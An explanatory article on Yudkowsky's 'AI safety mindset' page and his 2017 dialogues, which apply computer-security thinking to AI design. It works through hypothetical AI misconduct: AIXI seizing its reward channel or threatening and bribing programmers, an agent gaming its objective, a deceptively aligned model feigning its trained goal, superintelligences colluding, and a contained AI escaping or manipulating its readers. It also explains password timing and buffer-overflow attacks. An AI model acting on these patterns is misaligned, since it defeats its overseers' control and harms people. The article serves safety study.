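# "AI Safety Mindset": Yudkowsky's Case for Designing AI Like a Secure System

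## The security mindset before it was applied to AI

"AI safety mindset" is a reference page from the mid-2010s, written largely by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI. Yudkowsky argues that designing an AI smarter than its designers takes much the same habits as defending a computer against intelligent attackers, because in both cases something will search hard for possibilities the designer overlooked. He adds that designers should build an AI that nobody has to outwit, a rule with no close counterpart in computer security.

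Yudkowsky opens most sections of the page with a quotation. Three of these quotations come from two short pieces about ordinary security from March 2008, one by Bruce Schneier and one by Ed Felten. Neither mentions AI, but readers of both raised the same complaint, which is also relevant to the AI argument.

### Schneier's essay

*The Security Mindset*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, opens with a story about an ant farm. Schneier is a cryptographer who writes about security for general readers. The essay first ran on Wired.com, and he posted it on his blog on 25 March 2008. Years earlier, he and a friend had opened an ant farm and found no ants in the box, only a card on which the buyer writes an address for the manufacturer to mail the ants to. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier was struck that the company would "send a tube of live ants to anyone you tell them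 to."

His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to one owner, who paints it on valuables so that the mark can later prove ownership. Schneier thought a better use would be to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police. The scheme works only as long as people paint their own things, because the mark shows whose liquid it is but not who applied it.

Schneier describes the security mindset as the habit of thinking about how things can be made to fail, whereas good engineers think about how to make them work. Security professionals take the position of an adversary, an intelligent agent that deliberately searches for ways to break a system. Schneier says the good ones can't switch the habit off, and can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might shoplift. He blames the lack of this mindset for insecure voting machines, medical devices and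 internet protocols, whose designers were so busy getting them to work that they never asked how someone might exploit them.

Schneier doubted that teachers could do much to instill the security mindset, and thought it far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking. He was therefore interested in a course then running in Seattle. The University of Washington's *CSE 484* (2008) was an undergraduate computer security class under Tadayoshi Kohno, who expected students to arrive with a good grounding in data structures and algorithms. Alongside the technical work, students had to post a story or comment to a class blog every week. The course staff wanted them to think about security whenever they read the news or heard about a new product, according to the University of Washington's *Example Security Review #4*. A year later, blog posts counted for 15 percent of the undergraduate grade,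 according to the University of Washington (2009).

The students reviewed smart pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and the security of their own dorms. Schneier described in detail a recent post by a student who had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant her last name. Most customers would enjoy the convenience, but she wondered whether anyone who knew a customer's name could drive off in that customer's car, and she worked out how a thief might do it. Schneier quibbled that her analysis left out the dealership's liability and insurance, but he thought she could learn about such things later. He cared more that she had noticed the problem.

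This is weak evidence that the course taught the habit. Students who sign up for a security class may already have it, and a good blog post doesn't show whether they learned it there. Schneier left open how much of it is innate.

### Felten's harmless failures

Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied within the week in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He began with the obvious response to the ant farm example, which is to ask why it matters. Even Schneier had named no terrible consequence of a stray tube of ants. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that the company ships only workers and never a queen, so a misdirected tube can't start a colony.

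Felten answered that a person with the security mindset will be irritated anyway, will feel that somebody should have prevented it, and will remember it in case it becomes relevant. He called such cases harmless failures, in which an adversary can cause something anomalous that does no direct harm. They deserve attention because a clever adversary can often combine several of them into something dangerous. A commenter gave a similar example. After a notorious spammer told reporters that people who disliked his email could just delete it, his critics went to hundreds of websites and signed him up for paper catalogs, which arrived in overwhelming numbers. The catalog companies had the same weakness as the ant farm company, since they would mail things to any address a stranger supplied.

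Felten's own example was donotreply.com. Companies that send automatic email, such as airline delay notices, often don't want replies, so some use a made-up sender address like donotreply@donotreply.com. But anyone could register donotreply.com, and someone did. When an email can't reach its recipient, the mail system sends a notice back to the apparent sender, sometimes with a copy of the original message. The owner of donotreply.com therefore began to receive other people's mail, including bank account statements and site information about military bases in Iraq.

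Felten saw two ways the companies could have avoided this. They could have thought carefully about what mail might go to the false address and realized that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have decided that sending mail to a domain they didn't control was a bad idea, even if they couldn't say what harm would come of it. The first way depends on being clever enough to foresee the harm, whereas the second, Felten wrote, "always protects you". He concluded that a designer shouldn't rely on cleverness when somebody more clever and more motivated is probably out there. The second way would also have been easy. A commenter mentioned RFC 2606, an internet standards document that reserves certain names, such as those ending in ".invalid", so that nobody can register them.

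"Always" is too strong, though. Felten assumed that the companies knew they didn't own the domain and dismissed the problem. The first commenter on his post thought it more likely that they expected nobody to reply and never realized that automatic systems would use the address anyway. If so, the second way wouldn't have helped them either, because people can only remove an anomaly they have noticed. Precautions also have drawbacks. In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader named Brad Templeton compared cheap department stores, which have guards and tag sensors at the door, with nicer ones that scatter the tills around the floor and accept some theft. A world run on the security mindset, he wrote, would be an armed camp with a moat around it. Felten himself was less strict and wanted harmless failures stamped out "when we can."

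Password storage is the standard case where the second way has become routine, and Yudkowsky uses it on his page. A website could check passwords against a stored list, which is harmless as long as no outsider reads it, and a confident engineer could give reasons why no outsider will. Security engineers instead store the output of a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the site hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. The site also adds a random string called a salt to each password before hashing it, so that a thief can't look up the hash in a ready-made table of hashes of common passwords. Someone who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords, even if the engineer never worked out how the theft might happen.

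### Don't good engineers do this already?

Within three hours of Schneier's post, a reader called Fred P objected that good engineering already requires thinking about failures, intentional or not, and how to cope with them. Another, YWo, agreed more rudely, arguing that police officers, accountants and intelligence analysts all look for failures in their own fields, and that security people talk about their special outlook because it flatters them. Felten's readers said much the same. One wrote that when many processes run at once with no common clock, chance is "more devious than any human adversary" over a few billion events.

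Pat Cahalan gave the best short reply, again under Schneier's essay. He agreed that engineers examine failures, but said these are mostly "unintelligent failure modes": a sideways force on a building greater than the design allows, a flood that softens the soil, lightning on a power line. Security professionals study failures that people cause deliberately. A reader called markm, who had spent 17 years as a test engineer at an electronics plant, supported this distinction. He described himself as professionally paranoid about equipment breaking down by itself and users pressing the wrong button, but his job didn't include considering sabotage.

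One of Felten's commenters showed why the difference matters. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. The program that reads the file finds the first marker, then looks for the same string again to find where the attachment stops. If the attachment happened to contain the marker, the program would stop too early. But 32 bytes are 256 bits, so the chance that any given stretch of the attachment matches is 1 in 2^256, and an engineer can reasonably skip checking for one. Now suppose the "random" string comes from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter. It still looks random to anyone who doesn't know those values, but someone who does can guess which markers are coming and write a file that contains them. The commenter put the chance of a match in that case at 1 in 100 or worse.

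The calculation was sound for accidents because it measured how often a bad input turns up when nobody is looking for one. An adversary searches for bad inputs, so their frequency hardly matters, and the designer has to ask whether one exists that the adversary can find.

One objector, a later commenter on Felten's post, answered that when he has to guarantee a system's integrity, he models its failures as if they were deliberate attacks, even though no intelligent agent is behind them, because that is the best way to do the job. This seems right, but it concedes most of the dispute. If the best engineers imagine an attacker where there is none, then the habit is real and useful, and the remaining disagreement is over whether it is unique to security people. It may still not always be worth the trouble. Cahalan himself thought it often better in practice to listen to the engineer, since natural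 failures can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones.

### From attackers to optimizers

An AI under design is neither a natural hazard nor a human attacker, so it isn't obvious whether the security mindset applies to it. MIRI's blog post *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* starts from Schneier's essay and criticizes writers on the ethics and safety of AI for repeatedly asking how a solution will work when they should ask how it will fail. When MIRI hired researchers, it looked for people in the habit of asking how a solution will fail.

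One proposal for a safe AI is a system that is very good at prediction and only answers questions in text, choosing answers that it predicts will lead to the questioner's goal. Viliam Bur, commenting on the idea, imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will die soon and unavoidably, because it predicts that the patient will then despair and commit suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

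Nobody in this story wants to harm the patient. The system has an objective, a quantity it is built to maximize (also called a utility function or reward). Here it is something like "disease gone, at low cost". Optimization pressure is a systematic search for outcomes that score well on an objective, and it can push a system into states its designer never considered. If only one of a million possible answers is lethal, a program that picks at random will give that answer one time in a million, but a program that picks the highest-scoring answer will give it every time if it happens to score highest. As with the 32-byte marker, the rarity of a bad outcome offers no protection once a search can lead to it, even if nobody intends harm.

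Bur's thought experiment assumes a system that predicts people extremely well and has no other objective to restrain it. It still shows what researchers mean by alignment, which is making an AI pursue what its designers intend. The patient wanted to be healthy, and the objective left that out. MIRI also added a caution to the post that there is no sense in being infinitely skeptical of results that might help.

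### Arbital and the page's dates

Yudkowsky wrote "AI safety mindset" for Arbital, a website for explanations that he hoped would succeed Wikipedia. Alexei Andreev, the programmer who built the site, recounts its history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Yudkowsky pitched the idea to him in the summer of 2014. Andreev turned him down but changed his mind in January 2015, and they started work, with Yudkowsky designing the site and Andreev writing all the code. MIRI got a private test version at the end of that year. They wanted to explain AI safety first, but they feared that a site full of Yudkowsky's writing on AI would never win a general readership, so in 2016 the team turned to mathematics. Many people told them they wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost nobody wanted to write them, and the project ended in 2017.

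Arbital's pages on AI date from about 2015 to 2017, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, which lists Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among the main writers. The creation date of "AI safety mindset" is not available, but the page can't be older than the site, which Andreev began building in January 2015. It was last edited on 4 August 2017.

In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, announced that it had moved Arbital's public pages there with MIRI's help, because the old site was barely loading. The team put "AI safety mindset" first on its list of recommended pages, though neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI had endorsed the order. The page now credits "Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al." A mirror on GreaterWrong preserves the older Arbital version, including readers' comments.

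## The Arbital page and its first critic

Yudkowsky's security analogy covers how people check a design for clever and unexpected ways to score well on its objective. He doesn't claim that an AI is an attacker, so the analogy can hold even if the designers succeed and the finished AI is harmless.

### An agent that takes over its own reward

His central example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of a generally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No computer could run AIXI, but the definition is exact, so people can work out what it would do. AIXI receives numbers through a reward channel and picks the actions it expects to bring the highest total. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the channel and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the channel from them.

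A made-up example shows why. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1 a day, and programmers who are pleased with the agent send 0.9. If they run it for 1,000 days, obedience earns 900. If the agent instead spends 100 days getting control of the channel, earning nothing meanwhile, and then sends itself 1 a day for 9,900 days, it earns 9,900, or eleven times as much. Seizing the channel can still be the better choice when the attempt will probably fail. With a 20 percent chance of success, and no reward after a failure, the expected total is 0.2 × 9,900 = 1,980. Obedience earns more only when the chance of success is below 900/9,900, or 1 in 11. In that case AIXI would do what its programmers hoped, and they could watch it for the full 1,000 days without learning that its objective was flawed.

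Yudkowsky says the takeover is not a malfunction, because AIXI is defined to pursue only reward. He compares Hutter's oversight to assuming that people will paint SmartWater only on their own valuables.

He gives a second case from a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, thought that an AI whose goal was to compress its sensory data better would do science and create art. Both might help it more than doing nothing would. But the AI could do far better by building devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and later reveal the key. A million encrypted zeros look random, so the AI can't compress them until it gets the key, and then it can replace them with the key and a short note. No scientific discovery would bring such large gains for so little effort. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber was reluctant to search for anything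 that beat the activities he already valued.

### Some design against every attack

Yudkowsky wants researchers to presume that a new safety scheme fails until it has survived a sustained attack. Using a metaphor from logic, he contrasts ordinary engineering, where the task is to find a design that works, with security, where the task is to find a design that defeats every attack the opponents can think of. Logicians call the first kind of statement, "there is an x such that...", Σ1, and the second, "there is an x such that for every y...", Σ2. The extra "for every" makes a secure design harder to find. It also makes success harder to confirm, because the failure of all attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence about the next one.

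The contrast is too simple, because a bridge's specification also contains a "for every". The bridge has to bear every load its engineer allows for. But nobody chooses those loads to bring the bridge down. The engineer can estimate the heaviest traffic and strongest wind likely, add a margin, and usually assume that a bridge that survives these will survive anything milder. Attacks aren't ordered from mild to severe in this way, so a cipher that has resisted a thousand of them may fall to an easy one that nobody had tried.

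By this argument, an AI's objective is more like the cipher. Predicting that an objective will lead to a certain outcome implies that every other outcome the AI can reach scores lower, and a powerful optimizer will search through those other outcomes. Yudkowsky adds two more ordinary reasons for pessimism. Earlier safety proposals haven't been complete solutions, so the next one probably won't be either, and nobody has built a smarter-than-human AI before, whereas people have built many bridges. He wants researchers to work out what a partial idea would really do and which parts of it are still useful, instead of throwing it away or defending it as the answer until someone else refutes it.

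### Habits from cryptography

Programmers who invent their own encryption often arrive at some version of what Yudkowsky calls Fast XOR. They XOR the message with a secret string, byte by byte, repeating the string when it runs out. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The result looks random, but an attacker can XOR two stretches that were encrypted with the same part of the string. This cancels out the secret and leaves two pieces of ordinary language combined, which are much easier to untangle. The programmer assumed that an attacker would give up on seeing random-looking bits.

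He finds the same error in plans to control AIs by setting them against each other. The planners assume that two superintelligences would face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. They don't ask how the two might find a way to cooperate. Researchers have since formalized ways for players to cooperate reliably in that game, and Yudkowsky infers that superintelligences could probably coordinate in practice. That is a lot to infer from a result about a simple game, but it does mean that anyone whose plan needs the AIs to stay rivals should have to show why they would.

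People are also bad at attacking their own work. Yudkowsky quotes Schneier's remark that anyone can create an algorithm that they can't break. He recommends sending safety schemes to outside experts, even though he thinks researchers should keep some discoveries about building advanced AI to themselves.

Cryptographers prefer designs simple enough to reason about mathematically, and Yudkowsky uses the German Enigma machine to show why. Its wheels scrambled each letter, and in 1926 its makers added a reflector that sent the letter back through the wheels. This made the machine more complicated but weaker, because it could no longer encrypt any letter as itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a certain phrase could slide the phrase along the encrypted text and reject every position where a letter matched. If the encrypted letters are otherwise random, a 20-letter phrase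 has a (25/26)^20, or about 46 percent, chance of having no match at a wrong position, so this check eliminates more than half of the wrong positions.

Formal proposals also make disagreements easier to settle. Hay's objection to AIXI persuaded people because they could check it against the definition, and nobody could reply that the definition meant something else. Cryptographers don't insist on absolute proof, though. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on large numbers being hard to factor into primes, which nobody had proved for ordinary computers at the time.

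The motto "show me what you've broken" also comes from Schneier. Yudkowsky would ask anyone who claims to be an AI safety expert which flaws they have found in other people's proposals. New researchers at MIRI had to write a short program that would do something useful on an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power or, if they couldn't, one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do. The exercise rewards people for finding flaws they can demonstrate exactly. Yudkowsky concedes that even the most competent researcher may be unable to do that with a vague proposal.

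### Rare failures as major bugs

Felten wanted companies to fix harmless failures such as the donotreply.com addresses because an attacker might combine them. Yudkowsky worries about strange special cases in an AI's design for a slightly different reason. They show that the designers are using the wrong algorithm. Even if the designers can argue that a special case will never come up, the algorithm is still wrong, and an AI that optimizes to a superhuman degree might expose the error in some other way.

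He uses OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, as one model. Its developers treat any bug that crashes a program as a security flaw, however unlikely the circumstances. A crash shows that the code can behave in ways its developers didn't intend, and an attacker may be able to exploit that even if the crash itself does no damage.

His other model is NASA, which has no intelligent adversary to worry about. Suppose engineers discover that a space probe's operating system will crash if the seven other planets line up perfectly. They could calculate that this won't happen during the mission and leave the code alone. Under NASA's practice, he writes, they fix it anyway, because the operating system isn't supposed to crash under any circumstances. NASA has only one chance to get the probe right, and the flaw is evidence that its engineers don't understand their code as well as they thought.

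The standard takes a lot of work to meet, and he recommends it only for systems whose failure would be catastrophic and whose makers can't learn by watching them fail, such as the software for a reactor's control rods. The makers of a word processor can reasonably wait for a customer to complain. He admits that systems built to this standard still sometimes fail.

The probe is an easy case in one respect, because its engineers know what correct behavior looks like and can change the code that causes the crash. If researchers find a strange flaw in every known AI design, requiring them to fix all such flaws would stop them from building an AI until somebody has a better idea. Whether they should accept that depends on what would be lost by waiting and what other people would build in the meantime.

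### The password machine

The longest example on the page is an imaginary conversation between a cryptographer and the builder of a machine that performs a dangerous action only if someone enters the right password. The program answers "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to anything else, and the builder has proved mathematically that it can't give any other reply. He has also inspected the chip's transistors under a microscope. The machine stands in a fortress, in a room with 12 locks and explosives in the walls, and its only link to the outside is an Ethernet cable. The cryptographer says the password will probably be easy to extract, even though it is 20 random characters long and the one person who knows it has bodyguards around the clock.

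The weakness is how long the machine takes to return "Nope". The program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes very slightly longer to fail than one with the wrong one. The attacker tries each possible first letter, keeps the one that takes longest to fail, and moves on to the second letter.

Suppose the password is 20 lower-case letters. There are 26^20, or about 2 × 10^28, possible passwords. At a thousand guesses a second, an attacker who had to guess the whole password at once would need about 6 × 10^17 years to try them all. An attacker who can tell when each letter is right needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 guesses.

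The builder objects that random delays on the internet would hide such small differences. That is true for a single measurement, but the attacker can repeat each trial and average the results. Averaging n independent measurements shrinks the random error by a factor of √n, so a million repetitions make it a thousand times smaller. At a million repetitions each, the 520 trials would take 520 million guesses, or about six days at a thousand guesses a second. If that still isn't precise enough, the attacker can put the machine under heavy load to slow its replies.

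The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only which words the machine would send, and the attack used the time it took to send them. To prevent this, he would have to make every wrong guess take the same time. Even if he had never thought of timing, the standard precautions of limiting how often anyone can guess and storing a hash instead of the password would have made the attack harder. Yudkowsky mentions two real examples of timing revealing information. In 2003, researchers demonstrated a timing attack on web servers that used SSL encryption. Older Unix servers ran a slow password check only for valid login names, so the delay revealed which names existed.

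The cryptographer calls the builder's error Maginot Syndrome, after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Doubling the height of a 100-meter gate in the desert doesn't help if the attacker can walk around it. Yudkowsky suspects that attempts to contain a superintelligence would fail in the same way. The designers could allow it no network connection, but programs can make a computer's memory chips transmit on mobile phone frequencies. They could put the hardware in a metal cage that blocks radio waves, but there might be something else they hadn't thought of. He considers the people who read its output the weakest point, since nobody can guarantee how a human brain will respond to a message from something much smarter.

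### Not having to outwit the AI

Yudkowsky writes that against human opponents, security professionals can, with enough effort, force a major government to send someone to break into your apartment because it can no longer read your files over the internet. He doesn't expect them to do as well against an opponent that is to humans as humans are to mice. He thinks a security professional asked for an operating system that would stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

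Yudkowsky's last rule is that nobody should have to outwit the AI. A company can't decide what burglars want, but the designers of an AI choose its algorithm, so they can try to avoid creating an opponent. The first line of defense should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt people or defeat the other safety measures. He allows that a concrete bunker might be a sensible precaution in case that defense has a flaw, but he doesn't think designers should start with one.

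He turns the rule into a question, the Omni Test: would this AI hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything? AIXI fails this test. In the example above, a 5 percent chance of seizing the reward channel is worth only 0.05 × 9,900 = 495, so AIXI chooses the 900 it gets from pleasing its programmers. An omnipotent AIXI would be certain to succeed, so it would seize the channel and get 9,900. The weaker AIXI behaves well only because its chance of success is too low. An AI that fails the test may also keep searching for ways to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Yudkowsky thinks it is foolish to program a computer to run a search that will hurt you if it succeeds, even if you expect it to fail.

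The test is very strict because an omnipotent AI can bring about whichever outcome it ranks highest. An objective that ranks a million outcomes sensibly but puts one disaster above them all fails, just as AIXI's does. The test is also hard to apply to anything less exactly defined than AIXI, because nobody can make a real system omnipotent and watch what happens. Designers can use it as a goal, but they still need a way to build an AI that would pass.

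### The comments under the page

The first critical comments under the page are unsigned in GreaterWrong's copy. The critic agreed with the page that if you build something to maximize a quantity, it is sensible to assume that it might do so extremely well. But the critic thought Yudkowsky often relied on a much more speculative assumption, that gradient descent might produce a malicious superintelligence whenever people use it to do something impressive. (Gradient descent is the standard way of training AI models, by making many small adjustments that each reduce the error.) The critic found no defense of this assumption on the page.

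In a second comment, the same person explained the difference. You might train a system to pursue a target X and be unhappy when it achieves X, because X was a bad description of what you wanted. Or you might train it to pursue X and get an agent that pursues a different target, Y, which happened to go along with X during training. The critic expected most serious people to agree that an agent with the wrong target is a real problem, but not that it resembles computer security. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published a paper on this kind of mismatch, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Hubinger discussed on the podcast AXRP in 2021.

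Yudkowsky replied that he had only said the two fields are hard for some of the same reasons. When the target is a bad one, the designers have to foresee its unexpected maximums, so their ability to search the options has to compete with the AI's. Patching the target doesn't solve this, because an optimizer that can no longer take one bad option takes the most similar option still open to it. He calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. If AIXI's programmers somehow forbade it to touch the reward channel, it might threaten them until they held the button down. If they forbade threats, it might bribe them. To anticipate this, designers have to ask how the AI would respond to each precaution, as a cryptographer asks how an attacker would.

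He thought that training by default produces agents that pursue Y. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people have no explicit drive to do so and need technical training even to understand the idea. He wrote that a program trained to play Go will also optimize something merely related to winning, though with some work its makers can get close enough for it to win on the board. He saw the link to cryptography because a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y might deliberately pretend to pursue X. Designers who had removed every difference they could see between X and Y would then be like a programmer who has fixed all the known security holes. They would have to write down why they believed the remaining difference was small enough and let others look for mistakes.

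This is a good answer about what to do if such an agent exists. A system that hides its goals from its designers is an adversary in the full sense, so the comparison with security fits it better than it fits AIXI. But the habit of looking for flaws can't show that training will produce such a system. The reply supports that claim mainly with evolution, which is very different from training a model. The Go program had a gap that its makers could close, at least within the rules of a board game.

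Paul Christiano, one of Arbital's main writers on AI, later accepted parts of both concerns in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought there was probably no physically implemented reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible, which supports the lesson of AIXI. But he also wrote that training an AI to maximize a reward doesn't generally make it care about reward, so a trained model needn't behave like AIXI. He argued, however, that at some level of capability, AIs with many different motivations would perform well in training to preserve their influence over the world. Designers could then learn little from good training results about which motivation they had produced.

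Another unsigned comment on Arbital described many serious problems with existing approaches to controlling AI. Some were practical and looked fatal, such as making AI systems 100 times as expensive to run. Others were troubling mainly from a security mindset. The commenter worked on the practical problems and thought that MIRI's researchers cared more about the others. Time spent on one kind of problem can't be spent on the other, and the commenter believed that neglecting either could lead to failure.

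Suppose an approach has a 90 percent chance of failing for practical reasons and, independently, a 50 percent chance of failing because of a hidden flaw in its objective. It then has a 5 percent chance of success. Halving the practical risk raises that to 27.5 percent, while halving the risk from the hidden flaw raises it only to 7.5 percent. If the two risks were swapped, the hidden flaw would deserve more attention, so the choice of priority depends heavily on estimates that nobody in the discussion supplied. The commenter thought the arguments for MIRI's priorities mostly relied on implausible claims about future progress in AI, especially that it would be very fast.

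The commenter planned to be relatively relaxed about hidden flaws at first and to adopt the security mindset once researchers had a better idea of which approaches could work at all. The commenter suggested that early cryptographers would likewise have done well to first find the ideas needed for a practical system of secure communication. This plan is reasonable if researchers will have time to change course and can still repair their chosen approach. It is much riskier if the hidden flaws are part of the basic design, because researchers would then have to redo the work of making a design practical.

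## The 2017 dialogues on security mindset

Yudkowsky (2017) returned to the security analogy in two fictional dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. He posted them on 25 and 26 November 2017, and MIRI also ran them on its blog. The speakers are Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a computer security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky. He reuses much of the Arbital page, including Fast XOR, OpenBSD and hashed passwords, but mentions AI only in a few asides. He adds an explanation of why careful people still build insecure systems.

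### Why a search is enough

Amber asks why security should be a separate subject, since programmers already try to stop their systems from misbehaving. Coral asks her to imagine a program that takes in one kilobyte at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. Suppose 10^100 of them, or one in 10^2,300, make the program do something its designer didn't intend. Testing a billion random inputs a second, it would take about 10^2,291 seconds to find one, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. An attacker who understands the program may still be able to find one.

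Amber later mentions a standard attack of this kind, which strikes her as far-fetched. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for its input and never checks whether the input fits. An attacker sends a longer string, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory, including the address of the code the program will run next. Random data there would probably just crash the program, so the attacker writes in the address of code that does what he wants.

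Amber concludes that the programmer has to outwit someone who may be smarter. Coral calls this almost right, but says optimization matters more than the adversary. Even a genius can't break a program that has no bad inputs, but if bad inputs exist, anything that selects for them is dangerous, even without malice, as in Bur's story of the patient.

### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Coral divides the security mindset into two skills. Ordinary paranoia means imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. Deep security, a name that Amber suggests, means removing assumptions that the system's safety depends on. Yudkowsky presents this distinction as his own, not Schneier's. People who lack even ordinary paranoia are "happy innocents". For example, the inventor of the Fast XOR cipher, when asked what could go wrong, may reply that the cipher is so strong that anyone who loses the password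 will lose the data forever.

Amber has ordinary paranoia. To protect a file of passwords, she would encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk, so that a thief would have to steal both the file and the key. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places. Amber feels this would be silly but can't say why.

The reason is that the thefts aren't independent. If a thief had a 10 percent chance of finding each key, independently of the others, seven keys would cut the risk to one in ten million. But suppose he also has a 5 percent chance of bypassing the code that hides the keys and reading the disk directly. That would give him all seven at once, so the risk can't fall below 5 percent however many keys Amber adds. Each hiding place also needs its own code, and that code may contain a bug that lets him in.

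If the system stores only password hashes, its designers don't have to assume that attackers can't read the disk. Coral would still protect the file and salt the hashes, in case the hash function has an undiscovered flaw or some users choose weak passwords. But she wants a first line of defense that should hold by itself. She describes an amateur who applies 20 homemade codes in a row, thinking that they can't all be breakable. She says the US National Security Agency would give the result to an intern, who would crack it in an afternoon.

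A few years later, a reader called niconiconi commented on the first dialogue and defended the use of many keys. In Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, the owner of a key splits it into shares and gives them to different people. An attacker has to obtain most or all of the shares. This works because the shares are kept in different places, whereas Amber's seven keys are all on one disk. Redundancy can therefore be a deep defense if no single flaw defeats every layer.

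Yudkowsky also gives outside review a smaller role than he did on the Arbital page, where it was one of his main remedies for people's inability to attack their own work. Amber expects Coral to praise outside review, but Coral classes it as ordinary paranoia. Coral says any competent programmer knows to ask skilled people to find fault with an idea, and the advice matters most for happy innocents, who can't find the faults themselves. Giving review a smaller role makes sense if reviewers only suggest more attacks, because a designer can block each one and keep the bad assumption. But reviewers can also question assumptions, as one of Yudkowsky's readers soon did with his password example.

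### The safety-story

Coral says a system's security rests on a safety-story, a chain of factual beliefs that together imply the system is safe. When Amber asks how to practice deep security, Coral suggests writing this story down and asking whether you believe every statement in it, though she warns that this advice probably won't work. The statements shouldn't mention what the designer wants to happen, which rules out "nobody can guess the password". Amber tries "the password is too hard to guess" and then "the password has high-enough entropy", but "too hard" and "enough" also depend on what she wants.

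Coral was hoping for numbers. Her first belief is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, so guessing one is as hard as guessing a random choice among 2^50, or about 10^15, possibilities. Her second is that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. She breaks this down into three beliefs: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. If each connection allows one guess a second, he can make 2.6 million guesses on each in a month, or about 8 × 10^11 in all. That many guesses would have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding a random 50-bit password.

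Anyone can now check the beliefs separately, and neither of the main ones is safe to rely on. A password's entropy depends on how someone chose it, but a website receives only the password itself. Coral's example of a good password, "correct horse battery staple", looks like four random words but would be a terrible choice now that it is famous. A site could guarantee the 50 bits only by generating its users' passwords instead of letting them choose.

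The limit on guesses holds only while the attacker has to use the login page. If he steals the file of hashes, he can test guesses on his own computers, and at a billion a second he could try all 2^50 possibilities in about 13 days. Coral's numbers therefore fail in the situation that hashing is meant to protect against. The former security consultant daozaich commented on the dialogue that anyone whose password has fewer than 80 bits should feel uncomfortable once someone has stolen the database.

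The same consultant found another assumption in the standard design, that nothing will leak from the site's memory. The site doesn't store the password, but the user still sends it at every login, and such a leak could expose it. Some cryptographic protocols remove this assumption by letting users prove they know the password without sending it. The consultant complained that nobody was using these protocols.

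According to GreaterWrong's topic page *security mindset*, one should make as few assumptions as possible, and each should be very certain. Fewer assumptions aren't always better, because two independent assumptions that are each 99 percent likely will both hold 98 percent of the time, which is better than relying on a single one that is 90 percent likely.

Yudkowsky says he included the exercise because he was trying to do something similar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. He wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with the statement that training by gradient descent on a certain measure of error can reach only networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would figure out how to kill its programmers. He admits that this is still not a neutral description of facts. He also doesn't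 say what the properties are, so nobody could check the statement as they can check Coral's numbers.

### An AI that waits for approval

Yudkowsky briefly steps out of the fiction to give a more practical AI example. He had been discussing how to measure a growing AI system's improvement, so that it wouldn't do too much thinking overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody's safety should depend on guessing the speed. He said the system should measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked what happened.

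If the limit is a 10 percent improvement, the system stops at 10 percent whether that takes a month or a millisecond. A person with a stop button can't offer the same protection, because the improvement may be over before they react. For the same reason, Yudkowsky would rather give an AI a list of permitted methods than a list of forbidden ones, so that an AI that discovers a new method while the operator is asleep has to wait for permission to use it.

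Vadim Fomin, a later commenter, relayed a friend's objection to Yudkowsky's account of how OpenBSD's developers treat crashes. The friend explained that they often make programs crash on purpose, because stopping a program that breaks a rule is safer than letting it continue. For example, a program can declare which system functions it needs, and OpenBSD makes it crash if it tries to use any others. The correction undermines Yudkowsky's example but supports his preference for systems that stop when they depart from what their designers expected.

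The self-suspending AI now depends on the measurement rather than on a guess about speed. It might acquire a dangerous ability that barely changes its score, or find a way around the limit, as AIXI might get around a ban on touching its reward channel. Yudkowsky accepts that the system might not work as intended, which he considers a better problem than a system that hurts you even when it works. He still wants an AI that would pass the Omni Test, so the pause can't be the main defense.

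### The merchant drones

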